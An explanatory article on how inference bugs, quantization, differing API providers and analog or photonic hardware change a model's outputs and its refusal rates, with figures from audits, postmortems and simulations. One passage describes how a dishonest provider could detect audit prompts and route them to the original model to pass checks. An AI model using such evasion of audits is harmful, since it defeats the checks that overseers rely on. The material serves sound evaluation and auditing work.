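Two of the three bugs had little to do with number formats. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The other was a faulty TPU setting that occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English reply.

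The third came from the code that picks the next token, which keeps the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability that is typically 99% or 99.9%, and draws one at random. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler ran some operations in FP32 to save time. Operations that should have produced the same most probable token sometimes produced different ones, and the code then excluded the most probable token.

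In December 2024, engineers noticed this happening at temperature zero and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method of finding the k most probable tokens ("top-k"). For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced speed.

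The postmortem reports quality faults but no refusal rates, so it is unknown whether any of the bugs made Claude less safe. A bug like the third could reduce safety in a way the flip model doesn't cover, because even a wide margin offers no protection if the software discards the top token. A model that gives "Sorry" a probability of 99.9% would then open with another token, which could begin a different refusal or an answer.

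Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and a trial on a small group of servers. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token and the evaluations were noisy. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Such a fault is harder to catch when it is rare. The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If an evaluator had sent 1,000 independent prompts, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers, and even if the model had complied with all eight, its compliance rate would have risen by at most 0.8 points. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user could get bad replies through a whole conversation while most users noticed nothing. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the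 bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### The same open weights from different providers

The company that runs an open-weight model is often not the one that trained it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found 29 providers in a sample from the last quarter of 2025, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The providers differed in speed, maximum input length and how they reported errors. Li, He and colleagues didn't measure safety, and they warn that their data don't show that the providers' replies are equally good.

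Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether providers returned the text one would expect from the published weights. They sampled replies to the same prompts from the original model and from a provider, and compared the two sets with a statistic:

D = E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2·E[k(P, Q)]

P and P′ are two replies from the original, Q and Q′ are two from the provider, and k counts the token positions at which two replies match. If two replies from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and replies from different sources match at 9, then D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the sources are the same, D is zero apart from sampling error.

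Gao and colleagues first tried their test on known changes, such as quantization to 8 or 4 bits. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, it detected a typical change 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and 11 didn't match Meta's weights. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in the trials, one or two would fail by chance. Some endpoints' outputs differed more from the original model's than a different model's would have.

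A failed test doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantization, a watermark, further training or a wrongly implemented setting, and it doesn't show that the model is less safe. The trials' prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages, so a build could pass and still refuse fewer harmful requests. The method would also work with harmful prompts, and Gao and colleagues note that k can compare labels instead of text, so an auditor could use a judge's labels of refusal or compliance.

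Providers often differ for reasons other than precision. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service for the Kimi models and those of other companies, and traces many odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings, such as the temperature. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who had trouble with Kimi K2's tool calls recommends using versions of the model with a corrected chat template.

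Moonshot AI now publishes six tests for providers, which take about 15 hours to run on two eight-GPU servers. They cover decoding settings, image input, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test requires long answers because short ones can hide cache bugs and quantization damage. The tests measure correct operation or quality but not refusals, so a provider could pass them with a build like the 4-bit Yi-1.5-9B, whose refusal rate fell while its perplexity barely changed.

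Providers can also have a financial incentive to deceive outside auditors. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a quantized model is cheaper to run, and that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the original model. *AgentProv* (2026) found that even an honest provider can fail an audit, because its own system prompt can change the text so much that a text-based test wrongly indicates a swapped model. It instead compares the model's choices of tools, which system prompts affect much less. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study in which checks on a model's output were unreliable at detecting quantized substitutes.

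A refusal may come from software around the model, which would further complicate a direct comparison of refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about biological research and attributes the differences in refusals more to the route by which users reach a model than to its weights. Almost all the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests standard refusal messages. The study compared different models rather than the same weights at several providers, so it doesn't show how much providers differ. A direct comparison would also need repeated runs at each provider, because Larsen found that refusals vary between runs of a single model.

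### Models trained in 4 bits

Some developers avoid the step from 16 to 4 bits by training the model in the smaller format, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20b. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2 Thinking with 4-bit integers, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. If the developer also runs its safety evaluation on the 4-bit weights, those weights are the digital reference, and a provider that serves them unchanged adds no rounding error to them.

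Converting such a model to another 4-bit format adds error. FP4's 15 values are unevenly spaced between −6 and 6. Converting a block to 16 evenly spaced values over the same range gives a step of 0.8, which preserves only ±2 and ±6 exactly. A weight of 1.5 becomes 1.2, and 0 becomes 0.4 or −0.4. BF16 can hold MXFP4 weights exactly because their scales are powers of two. For these models, a 16-bit copy can therefore be closer to the evaluated weights than a copy in a different 4-bit format.

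Training a model in 4 bits determines only the format of its weights. A provider can still round the activations or the cache, and the wrong temperature or chat template affects a 4-bit model like any other. The developer's safety results apply to the service only if the developer evaluated the model with the provider's cache format and settings, or if someone has measured refusals under them.

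## How analog and photonic hardware departs from the digital result

Every build discussed so far is digital, so someone with the same file, software and settings can usually reproduce its errors. An analog chip's errors come from physical effects. The gap between its results and the digital ones depends on which effect is largest and how much of the error the operator can correct.

### One multiplication in an analog core

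Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, describe an IBM research chip with 64 analog cores. Each core holds a matrix of 256 by 256 weights in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. A core of this type multiplies a vector by its matrix in five steps:

1. Software turns each weight W into a target conductance, G = W · G_max / W_max, where W_max is the largest weight in the core and G_max is the largest conductance that the devices reliably reach. Conductances can't be negative, so positive and negative weights use separate devices, and the chip subtracts one current from the other.
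2. The chip sends a pulse to each device, reads the conductance and corrects it with another pulse, up to 30 times.
3. Digital-to-analog converters turn the inputs into voltages. By Ohm's law, a device with conductance G under a voltage V passes a current G·V.
4. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that meet on a shared wire add up, so the wire carries I = Σ_i G_i V_i.
5. An analog-to-digital converter turns I back into a number, and digital circuits rescale it.

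Suppose the weights are 0.6 and −0.3 and the inputs are 1 and 0.5. Let W_max be 1 and G_max 20 microsiemens, and let an input of 1 become 0.2 volts. The weights become 12 microsiemens on the positive side and 6 on the negative side. The currents are 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 and 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 microamperes, and their difference is 1.8. A result of 1 corresponds to 20 × 0.2 = 4 microamperes, so the chip returns 1.8/4 = 0.45, the correct answer. If the first device's conductance is 12.5 microsiemens instead of 12, the chip returns 0.475.

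The IBM chip varies the length of a voltage pulse instead of its height, but the sum works the same way.

### Which errors stay and which change

Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, distinguish static errors, which stay the same from one multiplication to the next, from dynamic ones. The main non-idealities are:

| Effect | Cause | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Programming noise | The chip stops adjusting a device once its conductance is close enough | When someone reprograms the chip |
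| Circuit mismatch | Manufacturing leaves small differences between converters and between transistors | Different on each chip, but mostly constant |
| Read noise | Devices and circuits fluctuate | At every multiplication |
| Drift | The conductance of a phase-change device falls after programming | Over seconds to years |
| Temperature | Conductance depends on temperature | With the surroundings and the workload |
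| Voltage drop | Wires have resistance, so distant devices get less voltage | With the inputs and the weights |
| Converter limits | Converters have a fixed range and a fixed number of levels | Only with the design or its settings |

The IBM chip stops correcting a device once its conductance is within 5 units of the target. The largest conductance is 80 units with one device per weight and 160 with two, so the tolerance is about 6% or 3% of the largest weight. At a tolerance of 3%, a weight that is 2% of the largest one could end up anywhere between zero and two and a half times its intended value. In Gong's experiments with artificial errors, large errors in small values did the most damage.

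Part of the read noise is 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Averaging immediate repeats of a multiplication therefore removes less noise than it would if the errors were independent.

Voltage drops along a wire, so a device at the far end might get 0.19 volts instead of 0.20 and contribute 5% too little. The drop grows with the total current, so the error in one term depends on all the others, and no fixed change to the weights describes it exactly. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a related problem in a model of an analog chip, where adding the same numbers in a different order or grouping can change the sum. This can also happen in floating-point addition, but there the rounding rules determine the result.

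Digital software can choose a new rounding range for every token, while analog chips typically fix the range in advance because measuring it during operation takes too many resources. Büchel and colleagues add that the output converters must use the same range in every layer. Suppose that range is −10 to 10, with 256 levels. A layer whose outputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5 then uses only about 13 levels, and if another layer produces an output of 15, the converter cuts it to 10.

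To find out which errors mattered most, Le Gallo and colleagues programmed random weights W into all the cores of one chip and sent 2,048 random inputs x through each. From the outputs y they calculated Ŵ, the weights that best explained what the chip had done. The total error then has two parts:

y − Wx = (Ŵ − W)x + (y − Ŵx)

Part of the chip's error comes from weights that differ from their intended values. The rest comes from effects that no fixed set of weights can explain, such as read noise, voltage drop and converter distortion. With one device per weight, incorrect weights caused almost all of the error. Using up to two devices per weight reduced the weight error enough for the rest to become noticeable. The chip was about as precise as a digital chip with 3-bit weights when it used one device per weight, and its precision rose to between 3 and 4 bits with up to two.

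An auditor could use the same fit to load a chip's actual weights into a digital model and run a preliminary safety test on that model. The test would miss the second part of the error, and the chip's weights would soon change.

### Conductance drift

After programming, the conductance of a phase-change device falls according to

G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where t₀ is the time of a first reading and ν, the drift exponent, determines how fast the conductance falls. With ν = 0.05, a device retains 86,400^(−0.05), or 57%, of its one-second conductance after one day. Every tenfold increase in time removes the same 11%, so most of the loss comes early. The device loses 43% on the first day and only about a quarter of what remains over the rest of the year.

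If every device had the same exponent, one multiplication would correct this. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) describes the usual method. Right after programming, the operator runs known test inputs and adds up the absolute values of the outputs. The operator later reruns the same inputs and multiplies all future outputs by the ratio of the old total to the new one. In the example, the factor would be 1/0.57, or about 1.75. It would also amplify any noise added after the currents were summed.

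The exponent varies between devices, however. Suppose the average is 0.05, so that the operator multiplies everything by 1.76, but some devices have exponents of 0.04 or 0.06:

| Drift exponent | Conductance left after one day | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 63% | 12% too high |
| 0.05 | 57% | none |
| 0.06 | 51% | 11% too low |

After a year, the outer two would be 19% too high and 16% too low. For small differences, the remaining error is roughly (ν̄ − ν) · ln(t/t₀), where ν̄ is the average exponent, so the spread keeps growing even though the correction fixes the average.

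The exponent also depends on the conductance, so no uniform correction can be exact, as *Bayes2IMC* (2024) notes. The paper still applies 0.06, the exponent for about 8 microsiemens, to its whole network. Le Gallo and colleagues rescaled each core separately, but the weight error still increased over time.

Networks differ in how well they tolerate the remaining spread. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), rescaling each array of devices by a single factor kept test accuracy above 92.6% for a day on a phase-change chip. *Supervised Learning in Spiking Neural Networks with Phase-Change Memory Synapses* (2019) reports less success with a network that had to produce electrical pulses at precise times. Rescaling reduced the drop in accuracy over about four and a half days from 70% to 13.6%, and the paper attributes the remaining drop to differences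 in the drift exponent.

An early test can also miss the effect of drift. *Hybrid In-memory Computing Architecture for the Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) simulated a year of drift in an image classifier. Without correction, accuracy was unaffected for about 12 days but had dropped by 9.37% by the end of the year. Occasional recalibration limited the drop to 0.12%. This used about 5% of the training images to recompute averages stored in the network's batch-normalization layers, which standard chat models don't have.

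### Computing with light

Many photonic chips are built from Mach-Zehnder interferometers. A splitter divides incoming light equally between two paths, a phase shifter delays the light on one path by an angle θ, and a second splitter recombines the two beams. The delay determines how far the waves reinforce or cancel each other at each of the two exits. For light that enters at one port, the share that leaves through one of the exits is

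P = sin²(θ/2)

and the rest leaves through the other. At θ = 90°, each exit gets half of the light. If the phase is off by 0.1 radians (5.7°), the first exit gets 55%. At θ = 180° the first exit should get all the light, and the same phase error reduces its share only to 99.75%. The harm done by a phase error therefore depends on the weight that the interferometer represents.

Splitters have errors too. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly, 2022) reports that the split in a typical manufactured splitter is off by 2%. If both splitters send 52% of the light one way and 48% the other, the interferometer can never completely block light from its first exit. At least 0.16% of the power leaks through, which corresponds to 4% of the wave's amplitude, the quantity the network computes with.

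An operator who has measured the splitters can often compensate by choosing different phases. This works exactly when

2|α + β| ≤ θ ≤ π − 2|α − β|

where θ is the phase that a perfect interferometer would need, and α and β are the two splitters' error angles, which are zero for a perfect splitter. In the example, α and β are both 0.02 radians, so the chip can reproduce any setting from 0.08 radians upward but none below that.

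A mesh that multiplies by a 256-by-256 unitary matrix contains 32,640 interferometers, and light passes through a long series of them. Vadlamani and colleagues write that, without correction, 2% splitter errors are enough to severely reduce a network's accuracy. Two chips with identical phase settings but different splitter errors compute different functions.

Some photonic errors change with time. Many chips set a phase by heating a short stretch of the light path, so heat from a neighbouring heater or a change in room temperature can alter that phase. Crosstalk also arises when light or electrical signals leak from one channel into another.

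Shot noise occurs because photons arrive at random. When a detector receives N photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of √N, a relative error of 1/√N. With 10,000 photons the error is 1%, and halving it takes four times as much light. Some designers use optical randomness on purpose, so their machines are meant to give slightly different answers on repeated runs. In *Uncertainty Reasoning with Photonic Bayesian Machines*, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Borras and colleagues (2025) built a processor in which fluctuating light supplies the random samples for estimating how uncertain a network is.

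### Speed and precision on one photonic chip

In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated runs help. Their chip dims nine beams of light by amounts that represent the inputs and weights, and detectors add up the results at three outputs. It has no interferometer mesh.

The error in a single multiplication was 19.4% of the size of the correct result. Averaging four repetitions reduced this to 10.9%, close to the 9.7% expected if all the error were random. With further averaging, the error levelled off near 3%, mostly because the chip hadn't set the weights exactly. The errors stayed within 1.1% of their average over two hours.

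On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the chip classified about 98% correctly with averaging and 91% in its fast mode, which doesn't average. Some of the gap could come from the weights, because the researchers had fine-tuned the networks with two levels of simulated output noise, 10% and 20%, which roughly match the errors with and without averaging. An evaluation of such a system still has to record the number of repetitions averaged, just as an evaluation of a chat model records the temperature setting.

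CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was harder. The chip classified 72% of 400 test images correctly (standard error 2.2 points). One layer of this network has 8,192 inputs, so the nine-input chip has to split it into about 900 pieces and add up the results. Errors with a consistent direction accumulate in such a sum, while random errors partly cancel. Running that layer on a digital processor raised accuracy by 6%.

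### Accuracy on electronic chips

BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, stores each weight digitally in 6 bits but multiplies in analog. The weight sets the strength of a current pulse, the input sets its length, and a capacitor collects the charge. The stored weights can't drift, so the errors come from the analog circuits. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (Weis, Spilger and colleagues, 2020) reports that before calibration, the effect of the same input was up to four times as strong in one circuit as in another. Calibration reduced the variation to 7%.

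The table compares the accuracy of two BrainScaleS-2 networks and one on the IBM chip with digital versions, in percent.

| Chip and network | Task | Digital | Analog |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2, convolutional, calibrated | MNIST | 98.29 | 92.13 |
| The same, retrained on the chip | MNIST | 98.29 | 98.01 |
| BrainScaleS-2, dense, calibrated | MNIST | 97.43 | 92.46 |
| The same, retrained on the chip | MNIST | 97.43 | 96.30 |
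| IBM phase-change chip, one device per weight | CIFAR-10 | 93.67 | 92.23 |
| The same, up to two devices per weight | CIFAR-10 | 93.67 | 92.81 |

Rounding caused little of the accuracy loss in the convolutional network on BrainScaleS-2. On 10,000 digits, the digital network made 171 mistakes. Rounding its weights to 6 bits in software raised that to 190, and moving the rounded network to the calibrated chip raised it to 787. Retraining with the chip in the loop, so that the training software used the chip's real outputs, reduced the total to 199.

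This retraining can compensate even for poor calibration. When Weis and colleagues removed the calibration of two important circuit properties, the dense network still recovered to 96.07% after one pass through the training data. But training in the loop fits the weights to a particular chip, so they may work less well on another. It also produces new weights that earlier safety tests did not cover.

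Englund (2025), in *Photonics for AI*, reports a similar result for photonic hardware. A photonic network trained directly on its chip scored 92.7% on a test set, the same as a digital model with the same number of weights.

The IBM network had already been trained with simulated noise and needed no retraining on the chip. Le Gallo and colleagues traced most of its remaining accuracy loss to weight errors and another 0.2 to 0.3 points to 8-bit rounding. A simulation with only those two effects nearly matched the measured accuracy.

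A network that writes captions for photographs used all 64 of the chip's cores. The chip's average scores were almost identical to the software's, but some captions differed, and the chip's were sometimes better and sometimes worse. Many quantized chat models show the same pattern.

These tests cover image recognition, character prediction and captioning, and none of them involves refusing a request. The networks are also very small. Büchel and colleagues note that the noise-tolerant networks previously tested on chips had fewer than 50 million parameters.

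### The photonic processors of 2025

Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues (2025) presented a more capable processor, from the company Lightmatter, in the *Nature* paper *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*. It combines four photonic and two electronic chips, according to Science News' *New computer chips do math with light*. It performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power, according to Physics World. It uses a 16-bit block format similar to the smaller ones described earlier.

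Lightmatter's photonic processor ran ResNet, an image classifier, and BERT, a language model that classifies text, with accuracy that Physics World describes as rivalling that of electronic processors. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* claims "near-electronic precision" for ResNet and also lists NanoGPT, a small text generator demonstrated on Shakespeare's works. This is good evidence that photonic hardware can run standard networks, but many individual answers can change even when average accuracy stays similar. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes the processor as research and the company's current focus as connecting chips to each other.

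*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes another processor in the same volume of *Nature*. It was designed to solve optimization problems quickly, so it offers less evidence about trained networks.

Microsoft's analog optical computer works differently. Tiny lamps represent the network's state, a panel of adjustable pixels holds the weights, and detectors add up the light. Analog electronics then feed the result back to the lamps, and the loop repeats about every 20 nanoseconds:

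s_next = α·s + β·W·tanh(s) + b + x

Here s is the state, W the weights, x the processed input, b a trained constant, and α and β fixed factors. After about nine rounds, s stops changing, and a digital layer turns its final value into an answer.

Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* that this design resists noise because each round pulls the state back toward its resting point. That should work well for noise that is new each round, but an error in W moves the resting point itself, so more rounds won't remove it.

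The machine built by Kalinin and colleagues has 16 light sources and 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. They trained networks on a "digital twin", a software model of the machine's measured behaviour, and then moved the weights to the hardware. On two image tests, the hardware and the twin chose the same label for 99.8% of inputs. Tasks with a continuous output were more sensitive to noise, because any noise changes the output, whereas a label changes only if the noise exceeds the gap between the top two labels' scores. For these tasks, the researchers averaged up to 11 runs to get smooth curves.

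### Mortgage decisions on a digital twin

In the preprint *Analog Optical Inference on Million-Record Mortgage Data*, Berloff, Koptev and Malkov (2026) used the twin for a more consequential task, predicting from US records whether a lender had granted or denied a mortgage. They tested their trained models on 190,607 applications and compared them with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The score is the average of the percentage accuracies on granted and denied applications.

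| Model | Original data | Data reduced to 127 yes/no values |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 97.9 | 89.5 |
| Small digital neural network | 97.2 | 89.6 |
| Optical computer, simulated with imperfections | 94.6 | 89.4 |
| Optical computer, simulated without imperfections | 93.9 | – |

Berloff and colleagues attribute the gap of about 3 points between 94.6% and 97.9% mainly to the optical network's architecture, which reuses one small matrix where the digital network has separate layers. Removing seven measured hardware imperfections from the simulation, including uneven amplifiers and crosstalk between detectors, didn't improve the score. The digital network had almost the same number of parameters and scored 2.6 points higher, though differences in how the researchers prepared the data could explain part of this. Tripling the width of the optical network added only 0.5 points.

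Encoding made a larger difference. Reducing the data to yes/no values lowered the digital models' scores by about 8 points and the optical model's by about 5, and all of them then scored about the same.

The estimate of zero hardware loss is uncertain because it rests on only three training runs for each version, and the 95% interval for the optical score is about ±1.3 points. One version was trained with the imperfections and the other without them, so the result shows that training can work around known distortions, but not what would happen to a finished model moved to hardware it wasn't trained for. All seven imperfections are fixed distortions, so the simulation doesn't test random noise or drift. Kalinin and colleagues compared the twin with the real machine on images, not on mortgage data.

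The comparison of averages also doesn't show changes for individual applicants. If the real machine's and its twin's outputs differed on 0.2% of applications, as they did on images, about 380 people in the test set would get a different decision, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

### Why testing one chip isn't enough

If a user reports that a quantized build answers a dangerous request, the developer can usually reproduce the reply by loading the same file in the same configuration.

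Writing the same weights to a second analog chip, or rewriting them to the same one, produces new programming errors, and Kaya's random builds suggest that such errors can shift refusals in either direction. Even if a chip isn't reprogrammed, read noise can change the answer to a borderline prompt between runs, and drift and temperature alter the chip between tests.

Calibration narrows these differences but doesn't eliminate them. It can correct a converter that always reads 3% too high, or the average loss of conductance in a core. According to Büchel and colleagues, it can't correct the random part of programming noise, read noise or drift, so developers also train networks to tolerate noise. Klein found that this training works best when the noise in training matches the noise in use, and that temperature changes make that match hard to maintain.

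An operator may correct hardware errors by rescaling a core, averaging more runs, moving a sensitive layer to a digital processor or retraining the network on its chip. Each correction can raise accuracy, but it also creates a new build that computes a different function from the one the evaluator tested. For chat models, this problem is still studied mostly in simulation. The IBM chip holds about 4.2 million weights, so a model with a billion parameters would need roughly 240 chips.

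## Language models on analog hardware

Most research on analog language models uses simulation. Researchers measure the errors of a small chip, fit a statistical model to them, and add random errors of the same size to the weights of a language model running on GPUs. Each set of random errors stands for one programmed chip. One group has also used real analog chips for part of the calculation.

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from simulations by Büchel and colleagues at IBM, presented at NeurIPS 2025. They tested Phi-3-mini, which has more than 3 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Their simulated machine multiplies by the model's fixed weights in analog circuits, with 8-bit inputs and outputs. It does everything else, including the attention calculation, in 16-bit digital arithmetic and keeps the KV cache at 16 bits.

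The simulated errors follow measurements of IBM's 64-core phase-change chip and cover programming noise, the largest source of error on that chip. The noise has a standard deviation of about 2% of the largest weight for weights near zero and about 8% for the largest ones, so small weights have the largest errors relative to their size. The average signal-to-noise ratio in Phi-3-mini was 12 decibels, or an error of about a quarter of a weight's size. The 4-bit rounding in Kaya's experiments changed a typical matrix by about 9%. The two figures use different averages, but the simulated analog noise is probably the larger disturbance.

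### Training a model to tolerate noise

Hardware-aware training adapts a model to these errors before anyone programs it onto a chip. Büchel and colleagues call the result an analog foundation model, and produce it in four steps:

1. The original model writes 20 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of the amount used in its first training.
2. A copy of the model learns to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities on that text, a method called distillation.
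3. During each forward pass, the training software adds fresh noise to the copy's weights and rounds the inputs and outputs of each layer to 8 bits.
4. After each update, the software clips the largest weights.

The noise in the third step is

W_noisy = W + γ · W_max · τ

where W_max is the largest absolute weight in the same channel and τ is a new standard normal random number for each weight. The constant γ was 0.02 for Phi-3-mini and 0.03 for Llama. The fourth step limits every weight to the range from −α·s to α·s, where s is the standard deviation of the weights in the channel. Values of α between 2 and 3.5 worked best.

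In a test on Phi-3-mini, training with weight clipping alone raised accuracy under simulated chip noise by 2.5 points, and adding noise during training raised it by only another 0.5. Clipping makes the noise smaller relative to the remaining weights. Suppose the weights in a channel have a standard deviation of 0.02, and one outlier is 0.2. The chip assigns its largest conductance to the outlier, so a weight of 0.02 uses only 10% of the range, and noise of 2% of the range is 20% of that weight. Clipping at three standard deviations reduces the outlier to 0.06. The weight of 0.02 then uses a third of the range, and the same noise is 6% of that weight.

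The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning. The noisy results are averages over ten random draws. LLM-QAT trains a model with 4-bit rounding, and SpinQuant rotates the activations and rounds the weights to 4 bits without retraining.

| Version | Phi-3-mini, no noise | Phi-3-mini, noise | Llama-3.2-1B, no noise | Llama-3.2-1B, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
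| Original, 16-bit | 70.0 | 62.0 | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| Analog foundation model | 68.4 | 66.2 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 65.7 | 60.6 | 40.2 | 37.9 |
| SpinQuant, 4-bit | 67.6 | 43.7 | 42.4 | 33.0 |

The adapted models score about 2 points lower than the originals without noise and 4 to 5 points higher with it. Their scores also vary less from chip to chip. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original Phi-3-mini averaged 58.5% under noise with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, while the adapted model averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points.

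Training also helped with noise it hadn't included. When the researchers doubled the chip noise, the original Phi-3-mini averaged 33.6% and the adapted one 58.1%. With noise measured on a different kind of memory, resistive RAM, the averages were 59.7% and 65.6%.

Drift still reduced accuracy considerably. In a separate simulation with programming noise, read noise and drift, Phi-3-mini answered multiple-choice questions from medical exams, where guessing would score about 22%. The adapted model scored 49.7% without noise, 45.9% one minute after programming and 33.7% after a year. The original model scored 52.9%, 43.5% and 29.3% under the same conditions.

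As with weaker digital builds, repeated attempts can make up for lost accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the original Phi-3-mini solved 35.2% in one attempt without noise and 18.3% with it. When a reward model helped choose among 256 noisy attempts, the score rose to 41.4%.

### Refusals under simulated noise

Büchel and colleagues measured refusals with XSTest, which contains 200 harmful requests as well as the 250 harmless ones described earlier. GPT-4 labeled each reply as a full refusal, a partial refusal or full compliance. Partial refusals count toward the refusal rate for harmless requests but not for harmful ones. The figures are percentages, and those measured with noise show the mean and standard deviation over ten draws.

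| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 82.0 | 18.4 |
| The same, with noise | 73.3 ± 6.7 | 11.4 ± 4.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, analog foundation model | 81.5 | 16.0 |
| The same, with noise | 80.7 ± 2.5 | 16.5 ± 3.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, LLM-QAT | 84.5 | 19.2 |
| The same, with noise | 82.0 ± 3.3 | 17.2 ± 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 77.0 | 8.0 |
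| The same, with noise | 79.1 ± 8.7 | 11.4 ± 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, analog foundation model | 88.5 | 16.4 |
| The same, with noise | 87.5 ± 2.4 | 16.7 ± 4.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, LLM-QAT | 94.5 | 29.6 |
| The same, with noise | 92.6 ± 2.1 | 30.7 ± 5.7 |

Noise made the original Phi-3-mini refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often. Garbled output probably doesn't explain the drop. The researchers counted a reply with no reasonable answer as a partial refusal, so more garbled replies would have raised the refusal rate for harmless requests.

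Refusal rates vary widely around these averages from one simulated chip to another. If the rates for the original Phi-3-mini follow a bell curve, the model would refuse fewer than 65% of the harmful requests on about one chip in ten, and at least as many as the digital reference on about another one in ten. The original Llama's average barely changed, but it would refuse fewer than 70% on about one chip in seven. These spreads are wider than the 4 points assumed in the earlier illustration based on Kaya's results.

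Independent flips can't explain these spreads. If each request on each chip independently had a 73% chance of refusal, the refusal rate over 200 requests would have a standard deviation of √(0.73 × 0.27/200), or 3.1 points. The measured spread for Phi-3-mini was more than twice that, and for Llama it was three times the corresponding figure. A chip's fixed errors therefore seem to push many requests in the same direction, as the rounding errors did in Kaya's experiments.

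Hardware-aware training reduced the spread on harmful requests to about 2.5 points in both models, no more than independent flips could produce. This may matter more for safety than the gain in average accuracy, because testers can then judge the other chips more reliably from a few. On harmless requests, however, the adapted Llama varied as much as the original.

### The adapted model is a different model

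The training itself changed Llama's refusals. Without any noise, the adapted version refused 23 more of the 200 harmful requests than the original, and 21 more of the 250 harmless ones, which doubled its over-refusal. Adding noise then changed the two average refusal rates by only 1.0 and 0.3 points. Tests of Llama's original weights would therefore mispredict the analog version's refusals mainly because of the retraining. Phi-3-mini's refusals changed much less in training.

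A developer can therefore run a model on an analog chip with either its original weights or weights adapted to the chip, but the original evaluation does not carry over in either case. The original weights lose accuracy on the chip, and the model's refusals may differ from one chip to the next. Adapted weights are more stable, but the evaluator never tested them.

The better approach is probably to run the adapted weights on digital hardware, without noise, and treat them as a new reference. On XSTest, both adapted models' noise-free refusal rates were within 1 point of their noisy averages. The developer would have to repeat the whole safety evaluation on the new reference, since earlier tests of jailbreaks, bias and dangerous capabilities were run on the original model.

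It's hard to predict whether retraining will make a model refuse more or less often. LLM-QAT made Llama-3.2-1B refuse more often in these tests, but it made Llama-2 comply with far more harmful requests in Chen and colleagues' tests. The models, training texts and test prompts all differed, so it isn't clear which of them led to the opposite results.

XSTest was the only safety test among the paper's twelve benchmarks, and it covers just a small part of a safety evaluation. Its harmful requests are short and direct, such as asking how to burn down a house. It has no jailbreaks, forced openings or long conversations, and it doesn't measure social bias or dangerous knowledge. Under the flip model, jailbreaks may be more sensitive to analog noise than these direct requests. The researchers tested refusals only with programming noise, so the scores don't show how a year of drift would affect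 refusals.

### Adapters beside the chip

Retraining all the weights takes a lot of computing. For Phi-3-mini it took 96 older GPUs about 230 hours. Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, describe a cheaper method. The operator programs the original weights onto the chip once, and a digital processor next to it computes a small correction:

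y = x(W + E) + x·A·B

Here E is the chip's error, and A and B are two small matrices like those Abitante and colleagues used for unlearning. The training software draws new noise for every batch of examples and updates only A and B, so the correction fits typical noise rather than the errors of one chip. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter had about 0.52% as many parameters as the model.

In simulation on a small network, this worked about as well as full retraining. MobileBERT, which has 25 million parameters, scored 85.4 on questions about short passages after ten simulated years of drift, compared with 85.1 with full hardware-aware training.

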